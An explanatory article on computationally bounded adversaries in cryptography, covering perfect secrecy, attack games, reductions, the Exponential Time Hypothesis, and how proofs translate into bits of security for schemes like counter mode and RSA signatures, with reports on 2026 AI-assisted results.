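# Computationally bounded adversaries and concrete security estimates in cryptography

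## What is a computationally bounded adversary?

In cryptography, a computationally bounded adversary is an attacker who can use any strategy but only a limited amount of computation. Nearly all the encryption that protects web traffic, bank transfers and software updates is secure only against such adversaries, because an attacker with unlimited computation could try every key. Cryptographers therefore state security as a claim that no attack using at most a given amount of computation succeeds with more than a given, very small probability. The adversary in such a claim is an algorithm, and the claim covers every algorithm within the computation limit, including those that nobody has thought of yet.

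### Secrecy against unlimited computation

An older notion of security, from Claude Shannon's *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), assumes an enemy with unlimited time and manpower. Before intercepting anything, the enemy already considers some messages more likely than others. Shannon called a cipher perfectly secret if seeing a ciphertext never changes the probability the enemy assigns to any message. Equivalently, for any given ciphertext, every possible message must have the same chance of producing it.

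The one-time pad, which Gilbert Vernam patented in 1919, meets this standard. Sender and receiver share a random string of n bits as the key, and the sender combines it with an n-bit message by exclusive-or, an operation that gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they agree. For any message and any ciphertext, exactly one key encrypts the first to the second, so each ciphertext has probability 2⁻ⁿ whatever the message. An enemy who tries every key gets every possible n-bit message and cannot tell which one was sent.

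Perfect secrecy requires long keys. Reyzin's *Notes for BU CAS CS 538* gives a short proof that a perfectly secret cipher must have at least as many keys as messages. If no key decrypted a possible ciphertext to some particular message, an adversary who saw that ciphertext could rule the message out, and secrecy would not be perfect. So for any possible ciphertext, every message needs a key that decrypts the ciphertext to it, and these keys must all be different because each key decrypts a ciphertext to only one message. The parties also cannot use a pad twice, because the exclusive-or of two ciphertexts made with the same pad equals the exclusive-or of the two messages, with the key canceled out. Stinson's textbook *Cryptography* (1995) notes that the burden of delivering fresh keys has limited the pad's commercial use, though soldiers and diplomats have used it.

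With a shorter key, the ciphertext soon determines the message, at least in principle. Shannon worked this out for the Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by the same secret amount and so has 26 keys. Four decipherments of an English text were still reasonably likely after three intercepted letters, and only one after five. For a cipher that replaces each letter according to an arbitrary rearrangement of the alphabet, about 30 letters are enough. Once an adversary has that much ciphertext, only the work of finding the solution protects the message.

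### What a limit on the attacker buys

A large number of keys defeats only the crudest attack, which is to try them one by one. A rearranged alphabet has 26! possible keys, and Shannon calculated that a machine testing one key each microsecond would need about three trillion years to find the right one. (He took 26! as 2 × 10²⁶, about half its true value, so the wait would be about twice as long.) People still solve such ciphers with pencil and paper because they use other methods, such as counting letters. Shannon estimated that the letter counts of a 200-letter ciphertext remove 12 of the 26 decimal digits of uncertainty about the key. He wrote that the designer must be sure "no method whatever will break the system easily".

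If a cipher could meet that demand, the key could be short. Two people could share a short random seed and use the same public procedure, a pseudorandom generator, to stretch it into a long string that serves as their pad. *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography* (Rogaway, 2004) uses the example of a 100-bit seed and a 200-bit output. The output is far from random in Shannon's sense, since 2¹⁰⁰ seeds can yield at most 2¹⁰⁰ of the 2²⁰⁰ possible strings. An unlimited attacker can list the output of every seed and check whether a given string is on the list. A truly random string would be there with probability at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so the test is almost never wrong, but it takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps. An attacker who cannot run that many steps needs a more efficient test. If no test within the attacker's computing limits can distinguish the output from a random string, the stretched pad is as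 good as a truly random one against that attacker.

### The attack game

A precise definition must specify what the attacker may do and what counts as success. Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali gave one for encryption in 1982. Rogaway writes that before then, the only reason to trust a scheme was that smart people had failed to break it.

The standard is that an efficient attacker should learn nothing about the message from its ciphertext. Preventing the attacker from recovering the whole message is not enough. The course handout *Formal Models for Cryptography* describes a hypothetical cipher that leaks only whether the message, read as a number, is odd or even. In the usual computer encoding, "attack" is odd and "retreat" is even, so the leak would reveal which order was sent.

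"Nothing at all" sounds hard to test, but there is a way round. An attacker who could learn any property of a message could choose one message with the property and one without it, and tell their encryptions apart. The game therefore asks for just that:

1. A challenger draws a secret key at random and flips a coin to choose a secret bit b, which is 0 or 1.
2. The adversary sends messages of its choice to an encryption oracle, a sealed box that returns their encryptions under the secret key but never reveals the key.
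3. The adversary names two messages of equal length, p₀ and p₁.
4. The challenger encrypts p₀ if b is 0 and p₁ if b is 1, and hands over the ciphertext.
5. The adversary, which may go on using the oracle, guesses b. It wins if the guess is right.

If a cipher always turns the same message into the same ciphertext, the adversary can win every time with a single oracle query and almost no computation, however good the cipher is otherwise. It submits "Yes" and "No", padded to the same length, and receives the encryption of one of them. It then asks the oracle to encrypt "Yes" and compares the two ciphertexts. To be secure in this game, encryption must use fresh randomness, so that the same message encrypts differently each time.

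An adversary that always answers 0 wins half its games, so adversaries are measured by their advantage, the distance between their probability of winning and ½. Always answering 0 gives an advantage of 0, and the "Yes" and "No" attack has the maximum advantage, ½. An adversary that wins less than half the time also has a positive advantage, because reversing its answers would make it win more than half the time. Some texts, including *A Graduate Course in Applied Cryptography* (Boneh and Shoup, 2017), define advantage on a scale from 0 to 1, as the difference between how often the adversary answers 1 when b is 1 and when b is 0, which is exactly twice the advantage defined here.

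Other security goals require other games. A stronger game for encryption gives the adversary an oracle that decrypts any ciphertext except the challenge. Secrecy also does not prevent tampering. The one-time pad hides a message even from an unbounded adversary, but flipping a bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the decrypted message.

The games deliberately let the attacker do more than most real eavesdroppers can, such as have any message encrypted on demand, because a scheme that withstands a strong attacker also withstands weaker ones. The adversary also knows everything about the design except the key, a convention that goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883. Security in a game covers only the attacks the game models, so the game above does not cover an attacker who steals the key or learns secrets from a chip's power consumption.

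### "Efficient" and "negligible"

Some adversary has an advantage above zero against any cipher with short keys. If the key has n bits, an adversary can guess one at random and test the guess with the oracle. If the guess is right, the adversary decrypts the challenge; otherwise, it flips a coin. It wins with probability 2⁻ⁿ + ½(1 − 2⁻ⁿ), an advantage of 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾. For a 128-bit key, the advantage is 2⁻¹²⁹, which is too small to matter. A definition of security must specify how small an advantage is harmless and how much computation the adversary may use.

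The traditional, asymptotic definition ties both to a security parameter n, a number that usually sets the length of the key. Boneh and Shoup liken it to a dial: turning it up increases security but makes keys longer and encryption slower. An adversary counts as efficient if it is a probabilistic polynomial-time algorithm, which means it may make random choices and its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Running times of n² and n³ qualify. So does n¹⁰⁰, although it would be impractical. Running times of 2ⁿ and n to the power log n grow too fast to qualify.

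An advantage ε(n) is negligible if it shrinks faster than the inverse of every polynomial: for every c > 0 there is an n₀ such that ε(n) < 1/nᶜ for all n ≥ n₀. For example, 2⁻ⁿ is negligible, but 1/n¹⁰⁰ is not. A scheme is secure if every probabilistic polynomial-time adversary has only negligible advantage. Repeating an attack still leaves such an adversary with negligible advantage, because it can repeat the attack only polynomially many times, and a polynomial times a negligible quantity is negligible.

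The definition works only if n can grow. At any fixed key size, even trying all the keys takes a constant number of steps and so counts as efficient. This makes the definition awkward to apply to one particular key, and Boneh and Shoup warn that the formal terms model the intuition behind them "only very crudely". They informally picture a determined and wealthy attacker as running 10,000 computers for ten years. The concrete approach, which Rogaway and Mihir Bellare popularised, gives the adversary's advantage for stated resources. It sets no thresholds, so users judge for themselves whether that advantage is acceptable.

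### Every attacker, but not every key

The definition is a worst-case statement about attackers. A single efficient algorithm with more than negligible advantage would violate it, whether or not that algorithm uses known methods or behaves in a typical way. *Formal Models for Cryptography* sets aside as philosophical the question of whether people break codes with intuition that no algorithm captures, arguing that attacks on modern systems are complex enough to need automating anyway.

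The definition is average-case over keys, meaning that the probability of winning is averaged over the challenger's random choice of key. It could hardly require security for every individual key, because for any key there exists an algorithm with that key written into it, which wins when that key is chosen. A secure scheme may even have some weak keys, provided that the challenger almost never picks one.

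A problem that is known only to be hard in its worst cases is therefore of little use in cryptography, which needs problems that are hard in nearly all the cases that key generation produces. Designers choose the distribution of those cases with care. Half of all whole numbers are even, for example, so a randomly chosen number often has a factor that anyone can find. RSA, the best-known public-key scheme, avoids this by multiplying two large random primes.

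### Reductions

Nobody can test a scheme against every efficient algorithm, so cryptographers show that any successful attack would also solve another problem that they have reason to think is hard. Shannon suggested building a cipher so that breaking it would require solving "some problem known to be laborious". The modern form of the argument is a reduction, a procedure that turns any attack on the scheme into an algorithm for the hard problem.

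The stretched pad gives a simple example. Take the game without its oracle, so the adversary sees a single ciphertext, and suppose some adversary A wins with probability ½ + ε. We can use A to build a distinguisher D, which receives a string and decides whether it came from the generator or is truly random. D acts as the challenger in A's game. It takes A's two messages, flips a coin to choose one, XORs it with the string and gives A the result. If A guesses correctly, D outputs "generator"; otherwise it outputs "random".

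If the string is truly random, A is attacking a one-time pad and wins with probability exactly ½, however much computation it uses. If the string comes from the generator, A wins with probability ½ + ε. D answers "generator" whenever A wins, so the probability of that answer is exactly ε higher when the string comes from the generator, and D takes barely longer to run than A. Therefore, if no efficient distinguisher does noticeably better than chance against the generator, no efficient adversary does so against the encryption.

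The proof shows that the encryption scheme is secure if the generator is, but it leaves open whether the generator is secure. This is still very useful, because the generator is a simpler object than the scheme, and many schemes can then rely on a few problems that many people have tried to solve.

### Why no such guarantee is unconditional

Every chain of reductions rests on an assumption, and removing it would require settling whether P equals NP. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class for which it can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Finding a cipher's key is a search of this second kind, because anyone with a few messages and their encryptions can quickly check whether a candidate key fits. If P equalled NP, an efficient algorithm could also find a key that fits, and could decide whether a string has a seed that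 generates it. An unconditional proof that a short-key cipher resists every polynomial-time adversary would therefore prove that P differs from NP. This argument does not apply to the one-time pad, because no check can single out the right key.

The P versus NP question was still open in early December 2026, despite rapid progress on related problems. On 24 November, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) reported in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and OpenAI had each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP the day before. VP ≠ VNP is a counterpart of P ≠ NP for circuits that add and multiply. Aaronson had earlier lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%, after the same two companies refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture that certain NP problems need fully exponential time. In the November post, he put his confidence at 96%.

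Resolving whether P equals NP would not settle whether cryptography is secure in practice. If P equaled NP, almost all cryptography would be breakable in theory but not necessarily in practice, the cryptographer Nicky Mouha told Basu and Sabin (2026) in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*. The algorithm for solving NP problems might still be far too slow to use. A proof that P differs from NP would not guarantee secure cryptography either, as *Answer to thorny question could unlock internet security* (2021) explains in reporting on the paper *On the Possibility of Basing Cryptography on EXP ≠ BPP*. NP problems could be hard in their worst cases but easy on average, which would leave none that are hard enough on average to build a cipher from.

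### The problems that carry the weight

In practice, security rests on a handful of specific problems.

The simplest example is key search on a block cipher, which scrambles fixed-length blocks of data under a secret key. The attacker has some blocks before and after scrambling and looks for the key. AES, the most widely used block cipher, has keys of at least 128 bits, so exhaustive search faces at least 2¹²⁸ candidates. There is no proof that breaking AES would require solving some cleaner mathematical problem. Trust in it comes from years of failed attacks. The improved attack in Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) works only on a version with fewer rounds of scrambling than the real cipher.

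A hash function condenses a file of any length into a short digest, and digital signature schemes usually sign the digest instead of the file. A collision is a pair of different files with the same digest, so a signature on one would also be valid for the other. Collisions must exist because there are more files than digests, so security means that nobody can find one. For a digest of n bits, hashing about 2ⁿᐟ² random inputs is enough to expect a collision, which is why digests are about twice as long as keys of similar strength.

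RSA's security depends on the difficulty of factoring. Its public key contains the product of two secret primes, and anyone who recovers the primes can compute the private key. Multiplying the primes takes a moment, but no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer factor a well-chosen 2,048-bit product in a feasible time.

Elliptic-curve schemes use points on a curve that can be added together. Repeated doubling makes it quick to add a point to itself k times, even when k is hundreds of bits long. Recovering k from the starting point and the result is the discrete logarithm problem. On well-chosen curves, the best publicly known classical attacks take about as many steps as the square root of the number of points. A large quantum computer would solve both this problem and factoring efficiently.

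Lattice problems are the main replacement. A lattice is a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions, and the attacker has to find either a very short step between grid points or the grid point nearest to a given position. ML-KEM and ML-DSA, standards from the US agency NIST, use module lattices, whose extra algebraic structure makes keys smaller. In November 2026 Anthropic released a quantum algorithm that exploits this structure in some module-lattice problems. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, judges that the algorithm does not break lattice-based cryptography. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, finds that the algorithm needs vastly more computation than older attacks against the actual standards.

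Estimates of difficulty for all five problems start from the best published attack, and unpublished attacks may be better. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the US National Security Agency urged immediate upgrades to stronger encryption after AI companies privately disclosed previously unknown weaknesses in current systems. In a joint statement, government cybersecurity agencies said that recent AI advances posed no immediate and widespread threat to cryptography.

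## Why is a polynomial-time guarantee not enough to choose a key?

An asymptotic security proof gives little help in choosing a key length. It shows that, for any constant c, a polynomial-time attacker's advantage drops below 1/nᶜ once the security parameter n passes some threshold n₀, but it need not give n₀. For example, a secure cipher would still meet the asymptotic definition if it were changed to send messages unencrypted whenever n is below one million. The altered cipher would protect nobody in practice, because real ciphers use keys of a few hundred bits.

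A cipher can also fail the definition and still be safe in practice. An attack that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps on an n-bit key runs in polynomial time, so a cipher with such an attack is formally broken. With a 128-bit key, the attack takes 2⁷⁰⁰ steps, while trying every key takes only 2¹²⁸. The attack becomes faster than trying every key only when keys reach about 1,000 bits.

### Where two attacks cross

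Suppose a scheme has two known attacks. One is exponential and takes 2^(n/10) steps. The other takes n^(log₂ n) steps, which is quasi-polynomial, meaning it grows faster than any polynomial but slower than any exponential. Since n^(log₂ n) equals 2^((log₂ n)²), we can compare the attacks by comparing the exponents n/10 and (log₂ n)².

| n | Exponential attack, 2^(n/10) | Quasi-polynomial attack, n^(log₂ n) |
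|---|---|---|
| 256 | about 2²⁶ | 2⁶⁴ |
| 1,000 | 2¹⁰⁰ | about 2⁹⁹ |
| 4,096 | about 2⁴¹⁰ | 2¹⁴⁴ |

For large enough n, the quasi-polynomial attack is far faster than the exponential one. But at n = 256, on a machine doing a billion steps a second, the quasi-polynomial attack would take nearly 600 years and the exponential attack under a tenth of a second. A designer who looked only at growth rates would worry about the wrong attack at that size. At n = 4,096 the quasi-polynomial attack is faster, and a designer who knew only the exponential attack would overestimate the scheme's security by about 266 bits.

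Quasi-polynomial attacks exist. *Discrete Logarithms in Quasi-Polynomial Time in Finite Fields of Small Characteristic* (Wesolowski, 2019) presents one that Wesolowski developed with Thorsten Kleinjung. The attack computes discrete logarithms in fields such as those with 2ⁿ elements. Standard elliptic-curve schemes use different groups.

Real running times are harder to compare than those in the table because researchers usually state them in big-O notation, which leaves out constants. Restoring a missing factor of 1,000 in front of the formula adds only about ten bits to the security estimate. Constants in the exponent matter far more because they multiply the number of bits. If an attack takes 2³ⁿ steps rather than 2ⁿ, the estimate is 3n bits rather than n.

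### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026 the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, turned out to be false. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true or false to n variables satisfies every clause in a list. Each clause mentions at most three variables, as in "x₁ is true, or x₂ is false, or x₃ is true". Trying every assignment takes about 2ⁿ steps. ETH is the conjecture that, for some constant ε > 0, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in O(2^(εn)) time. If it were true, better algorithms might shrink the exponent by a constant factor, but the exponent would always stay proportional to n. Complexity theorists derived hundreds of other lower bounds from ETH.

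OpenAI announced on 26 October, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, that its model had refuted the hypothesis. Anthropic published its own model's refutation about six hours later, according to the timeline by Satoru Kanno, a Japanese security executive, 菅野, in *「ECDSA が破られた」は本当か* ("Is it true that ECDSA has been broken?"). Both companies also released proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Both algorithms count the satisfying assignments in time

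2^O(n log log n / √(log n)).

The exponent grows almost as fast as n, but its ratio to n shrinks towards zero, so for every ε > 0 it eventually falls below εn. Such running times are called subexponential. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) explains that a different algorithm for each ε would have been enough to refute the hypothesis. Here a single algorithm covers every ε.

Dias and Lima (2026) explain the main idea of OpenAI's algorithm with a small example in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*. Counting a formula's solutions is easier when the formula splits into parts that share no variables. Two separate halves of 50 variables each need 2 × 2⁵⁰ trials in total instead of 2¹⁰⁰. Hard formulas do not split, so the algorithm alters the formula until it does and then works out what the answer would have been without the alteration.

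Five of the eight assignments to x₁, x₂ and x₃ satisfy both "x₁ or x₂" and "x₂ or x₃". An algorithm can count them by scoring each clause 1 if it holds and 0 if not, multiplying the scores, and adding up the products over all assignments. Replacing x₂ in the second clause with the mixture (1 − T)x₂ + Tx₃ changes the total to 5 − 2T. At T = 1 the second clause involves only x₃, so the formula splits into parts with three solutions and one, and the total is 3 × 1 = 3. The slope there is −2, so extending the line to T = 0 gives the true count, 5. A large formula produces a curve of high degree instead of a line, so the algorithm needs values and slopes at many points. The slopes take the most computation because the formula splits at each chosen point but not on either side of it. OpenAI proves its best bound by a different method, which combines tables of numbers along a network.

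A shorter proof followed within about a month. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, describes an 18-page paper by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass, who call it elementary and self-contained. Mazor and Pass used ChatGPT extensively to explore constructions and proofs, but say the main ideas are their own.

### What still stands

The refutation leaves P versus NP open, since the new running time is far above any polynomial. It is also consistent with a conjecture nearly as strong as the old one, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) prove this hypothesis equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in O(2^(n^(1−ε))) time for any constant ε > 0. The new algorithms do not contradict that claim, because their exponent eventually exceeds n^c for every constant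 c < 1.

Many results that relied on ETH therefore hold in a slightly weaker form. For example, ETH implied that no algorithm could find the smallest vertex cover (a set of vertices touching every edge) of an n-vertex graph in 2^o(n) time, where the exponent grows more slowly than n. The older hypothesis still rules out algorithms that run in 2^O(n^(1−ε)) time.

Neither hypothesis would be enough to build a cipher on, because both concern only the hardest formulas of each size.

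### When the new algorithms start to win

OpenAI's paper does not state the input size at which its algorithm becomes faster than trying every assignment, but Szeider worked it out from the paper's parameters in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*. The version with the best bound tries every assignment on all inputs with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. That threshold has more than 39,000 decimal digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. The version in the main text tries every assignment below 2^(10¹⁰) variables. Szeider also checked the Lean statement and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, for a somewhat weaker bound that is still subexponential.

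The sizes are so large because √(log n) grows very slowly, so even a small constant in the exponent takes a huge n to overcome. Dias and Lima calculated where the general bound would drop below 2ⁿ for various constants. It would do so at about 10³² variables with a constant of 2, 10¹²⁶ with 3, and 10³⁵¹⁷ with 10. They also extracted the actual constants for formulas with a bounded number of clauses per variable. With those constants, the proof guarantees no gain over exhaustive search until the number of variables and clauses takes more than a billion binary digits to write down.

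Exhaustive search is a weak baseline, since better 3-SAT algorithms already exist. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) estimated that Anthropic's algorithm becomes faster than the best of them at about 2^(2.2 × 10¹²) variables for general 3-SAT, and his improvements lowered this to about 2^(8.6 × 10⁹). He also proved, in a simplified cost model, that no algorithm built on the same kind of recursion can be faster than they are below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. Refining this method will therefore not make it usable, though a different method might be. Both refutations are galactic, the term computer scientists use for algorithms that outperform the alternatives only on inputs too large ever to occur.

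### From formulas to keys

An attacker could write a cipher as a 3-SAT formula and look for the key that satisfies it, but the translation adds so many variables that the new algorithms lose their advantage. The formula needs variables for the intermediate bits of the computation as well as for the key. AES with a 128-bit key needs thousands of them, so an algorithm that is slightly subexponential in the number of variables can still be far slower than trying 2¹²⁸ keys. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) describes the same obstacle for certain graph problems, where the natural encodings use about n log n variables and the extra factor of log n is enough to cancel the whole speedup.

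Researchers have therefore applied the new counting methods more directly to a cryptographic problem. In late October a group in Bochum, including Akshima and Eike Kiltz, posted an algorithm for discrete logarithms on elliptic curves over prime fields, the kind that most standards use. *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*, a Slovak news report by kjfriedo, gives the algorithm's expected running time as 2^O(b/(log b)^(1/4)) for a b-bit field. The best general attacks until then took about 2^(b/2) steps. Diem (2010), in *On the discrete logarithm problem in elliptic curves*, had found subexponential algorithms only for curves over certain extension fields. On 24 November Shuchang Liu, Bingsheng Zhang and Kui Ren of Zhejiang University submitted a preprint to the Cryptology ePrint Archive with a version that uses no randomness.

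Neither paper estimates how many operations the new attack would need against P-256, the most common standard curve, but the number depends heavily on the constant in the formula. With C as that constant, logarithms in base 2 and smaller terms ignored, the attack takes fewer than 2^(b/2) operations once log b exceeds (2C)⁴. That threshold is 65,536 bits if C is 1 and 2²⁵⁶ bits if C is 2. The attack would help against a 256-bit curve only if C were below about 0.84, which is unlikely for a method that builds on OpenAI's counting algorithm.

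Kanno checked the Zhejiang procedure on P-256 itself. One stage alone, which tries combinations exhaustively, would take far more computation than Pollard's rho, the standard attack. He found no reason in the paper to change the usual 128-bit estimate, but he did not rule out a faster way of doing the counting.

Lattice cryptography has a similar result. In learning with errors, the attacker sees random linear equations in secret numbers, with a small random error added to each answer. The attacker has to find the secret or, in the decision version, distinguish these equations from equations with random answers. *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Han, Gao and Hu, September 2026), which appeared before the ETH refutation, solves some forms of the decision version in 2^Θ(n/ln ln n) time and as much memory. Its algorithm applies when the errors are very small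 or the modulus (the number at which the arithmetic wraps around) is very large.

Lattice attacks usually take time about 2^(cn) for some constant c, and the new algorithm is faster once ln ln n exceeds the ratio of its own constant to c. The crossing point is near n = 1,600 if the ratio is 2, about 500 million if it is 3, and about 3 × 10⁶⁴ if it is 5. ML-KEM uses dimensions from 512 to 1,024, and the analysis does not directly apply to it anyway because ML-KEM's equations have extra algebraic structure.

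### Do such results matter for deployed keys?

On one view, these algorithms matter only asymptotically, and nobody needs to replace a key because of them. The crossing points support this view, as does the reaction to the November 2026 quantum algorithm for module lattices, which Wang (2026) calls galactic in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*

Others treat an asymptotic improvement as an early warning. A subexponential algorithm shows that a problem has structure that earlier attacks did not exploit, and someone may later find a faster way to exploit it. Such an algorithm can greatly increase the key size a system needs. The number field sieve, which factors integers in subexponential time, works well at practical sizes, so RSA needs keys of about 3,072 bits to match a 256-bit elliptic curve. Its exponent grows roughly like the cube root of the key length,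 whereas the Bochum bound divides the exponent only by (log b)^(1/4), which is about 1.7 at 256 bits and 2.1 at a million bits. The Bochum result is therefore a weak warning, because it shows that an earlier bound can be improved but does not yet point to a practical attack.

OpenAI seems to take the possibility seriously. *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (int08h, 2026) quotes an article in The Information reporting that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff to stop using the company's AI on mathematics that might break cryptography. The problems he listed included satisfiability as well as factoring, discrete logarithms and lattice problems.

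In early December P-256 itself came into doubt. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) inferred from new US government advice that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken, in the cryptographers' sense of the word, but he did not know the details. By 4 December no public paper had explained the weakness. The Slovak report suggests that the subexponential algorithms may be the cause, but Kanno's calculation counts against that, at least for the Zhejiang method as published.

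The most specific rumour, reported in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific* (Cook, 2026), is that a new attack may cut the strength of an N-bit curve from N/2 bits to N/3. Such an attack would still be fully exponential, so almost nothing would change asymptotically. For a 256-bit curve, though, strength would fall from 128 bits to about 85. Breaking the curve would take about 2⁴³ times less computation, and users would need a 384-bit curve to get back to 128 bits.

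## How does a proof yield a number of bits of security?

The usual estimate of 128 bits of security for P-256 is for the discrete logarithm problem on that curve. A signature or key-exchange scheme that uses the curve can be easier to break than this problem. A reduction with explicit numbers limits how much easier, so simple arithmetic can turn an estimate for the problem into one for the scheme.

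### The concrete statement

Mihir Bellare, Phillip Rogaway and their co-authors developed the concrete approach in the 1990s. Its theorems have the form "every adversary that runs for time at most t and makes at most q queries has advantage at most ε", where ε is an explicit formula in t and q. This form suits block ciphers because, as Rogaway points out, they rarely have a natural security parameter.

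*A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption* (Bellare, Desai and colleagues, 2000) defines a scheme's advantage function as the largest advantage any adversary can achieve with given resources. It counts queries separately from computing time because attackers can compute on their own but must get genuine encryptions from the victim.

The choice of game also matters more when the numbers are exact. The encryption game described earlier has a single challenge. In the left-or-right game, the adversary submits many pairs of messages, and the challenger encrypts either the first message of every pair or the second of every pair. The two games are equivalent up to polynomial factors. A bound for the left-or-right game carries over unchanged to the single-challenge game, but converting a single-challenge bound to the left-or-right game multiplies it by the number of pairs. With 2³⁰ pairs,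 a bound of 2⁻⁴⁰ becomes 2⁻¹⁰. Bellare and colleagues showed that this loss is unavoidable.

### Counter-mode encryption

Counter mode uses a block cipher to make a pad. The sender encrypts the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on under the secret key, XORs the results with successive blocks of the message, and never reuses a number. Suppose an adversary A wins the left-or-right game with probability ½ + ε after seeing q encrypted blocks.

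The first step is to replace the cipher with a truly random function, which gives each number an independent random n-bit output. The pad is then a one-time pad, so the earlier reduction for the stretched pad applies. It turns A into a distinguisher with gap ε between the cipher and a random function.

A real block cipher differs from a random function in one respect that has nothing to do with its quality. Decryption has to be possible, so two inputs never give the same output. The fair comparison is with a random permutation, a random reordering of all 2ⁿ blocks. Among q outputs of a random function there are about q²/2 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 2⁻ⁿ. Unless some pair matches, nobody can tell the function from the permutation. Adding up the two steps gives

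ε ≤ δ + q²/2ⁿ⁺¹,

where δ is the largest gap with which any distinguisher, using q queries and about as much time as A, can tell the cipher from a random permutation.

Nobody can prove a value for δ, so it has to be estimated from the best known attack on the cipher. The other term depends only on the block size and the amount of data. For a cipher with 64-bit blocks, such as the old standard DES, encrypting 2³² blocks (about 34 gigabytes) makes this term 2⁶⁴/2⁶⁵, or ½, which is the largest advantage possible, so the theorem no longer guarantees anything. AES has 128-bit blocks, and encrypting 2⁴⁸ of them (about 4.5 petabytes) makes the term 2⁹⁶/2¹²⁹, or 2⁻³³.

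The extra term reflects a real attack, in which the adversary submits a long message of zeros paired with a random message of the same length. Encrypting the zeros gives the pad itself, whose blocks never repeat. Encrypting the random message gives random-looking blocks, which may repeat. With 2³² blocks of 64 bits, the chance of a repeat is about 39%, which gives the adversary an advantage of about 0.2. A better cipher with 64-bit blocks would not help, so the user has to change keys sooner or choose a cipher with larger blocks.

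For AES too, the amount of data encrypted under one key can matter more than the length of the key. If key search is the best attack on a 128-bit key, an attacker who spends 2⁸⁰ steps reaches a δ of about 2⁻⁴⁸. After 2⁴⁸ blocks under one key, the other term in the bound is about 2⁻³³, which is 2¹⁵ times larger.

Some systems cannot store a counter between messages, so they start each message at a random number. Stretches of the pad may then overlap by chance, and the extra term in Bellare and Rogaway's course notes *Symmetric Encryption* is twice as large as with a stored counter. In their example, a user encrypts a terabyte with AES as 2³⁰ one-kilobyte messages, and the term is 2⁻⁵⁶. The proof no longer gives any guarantee once the user has encrypted 2⁶⁴ blocks.

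### RSA signatures with a loose proof

The proof for counter mode loses few bits of security for moderate amounts of data, but the proof for full-domain hash, a simple way to sign with RSA, loses far more. An RSA public key consists of a modulus N and an exponent e. Anyone can raise a number to the power e modulo N, but undoing this requires a secret exponent d. The signer hashes the message to a number, which can be any number from 0 to N − 1, and raises it to the power d modulo N. To check a signature, the recipient raises it to the power e modulo N and compares the result with the hash of the message.

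The proof treats the hash function as a random oracle, an ideal function that gives an independent random answer to each new input. The forger may compute h hashes and obtain s signatures on messages of its choice. It wins by signing a message that the signer never signed.

*The Exact Security of Digital Signatures* (Bellare and Rogaway, 1996) turns such a forger into an inverter, an algorithm that receives a random number y and finds yᵈ without knowing d. The inverter runs the forger and plays both the signer and the hash function. For nearly every message, it picks a random r and announces rᵉ as the hash, so that r is a valid signature. For one message, chosen at random, it announces y. If the forger forges a signature on that message, the forgery is yᵈ. This guess is right about once in h + s times, so the forger's probability of success is at most h + s times the probability of inverting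 RSA in similar time.

The inverter can do better by planting y in many hashes. In *On the Exact Security of Full Domain Hash* (Coron, 2000), it announces rᵉ with probability p and y·rᵉ otherwise, with a fresh r each time. A forgery on a hash of the second kind is yᵈ·r, and dividing by r gives yᵈ. The inverter fails if the forger requests a signature on a message with that kind of hash, so when the forger succeeds, the inverter succeeds with probability pˢ(1 − p). The best choice of p is 1 − 1/(s + 1), which makes this probability about 1/(2.718s). The loss no longer depends on the number of hashes. This helps because a forger can compute as many hashes as its hardware allows, whereas a signer can refuse to sign more than 2³⁰ messages.

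Bellare and Rogaway had already changed the scheme itself to avoid the loss. Their probabilistic signature scheme, PSS, mixes a fresh random seed into each hash. The forger cannot predict the signer's seeds, so the inverter can plant y in every hash the forger computes for itself and still answer every signature request. The reduction is tight, meaning that it loses almost nothing.

Suppose RSA with a 2,048-bit modulus offers 112 bits of security, the usual estimate, meaning that any inverter's running time divided by its success probability is at least 2¹¹². Let the forger run for 2⁶⁰ steps, computing 2⁶⁰ hashes and collecting 2³⁰ signatures.

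| Scheme and proof | Factor lost | Bits left of 112 | Upper bound on forger's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-domain hash, original proof | 2⁶⁰ | 52 | none (the formula gives 2⁸) |
| Full-domain hash, Coron's proof | about 2^31.4 | about 80.6 | about 1 in 1.5 million |
| PSS | about 1 | about 112 | about 2⁻⁵² |

These figures leave out the inverter's own work of roughly one RSA computation per hash, which would lower every row by some bits.

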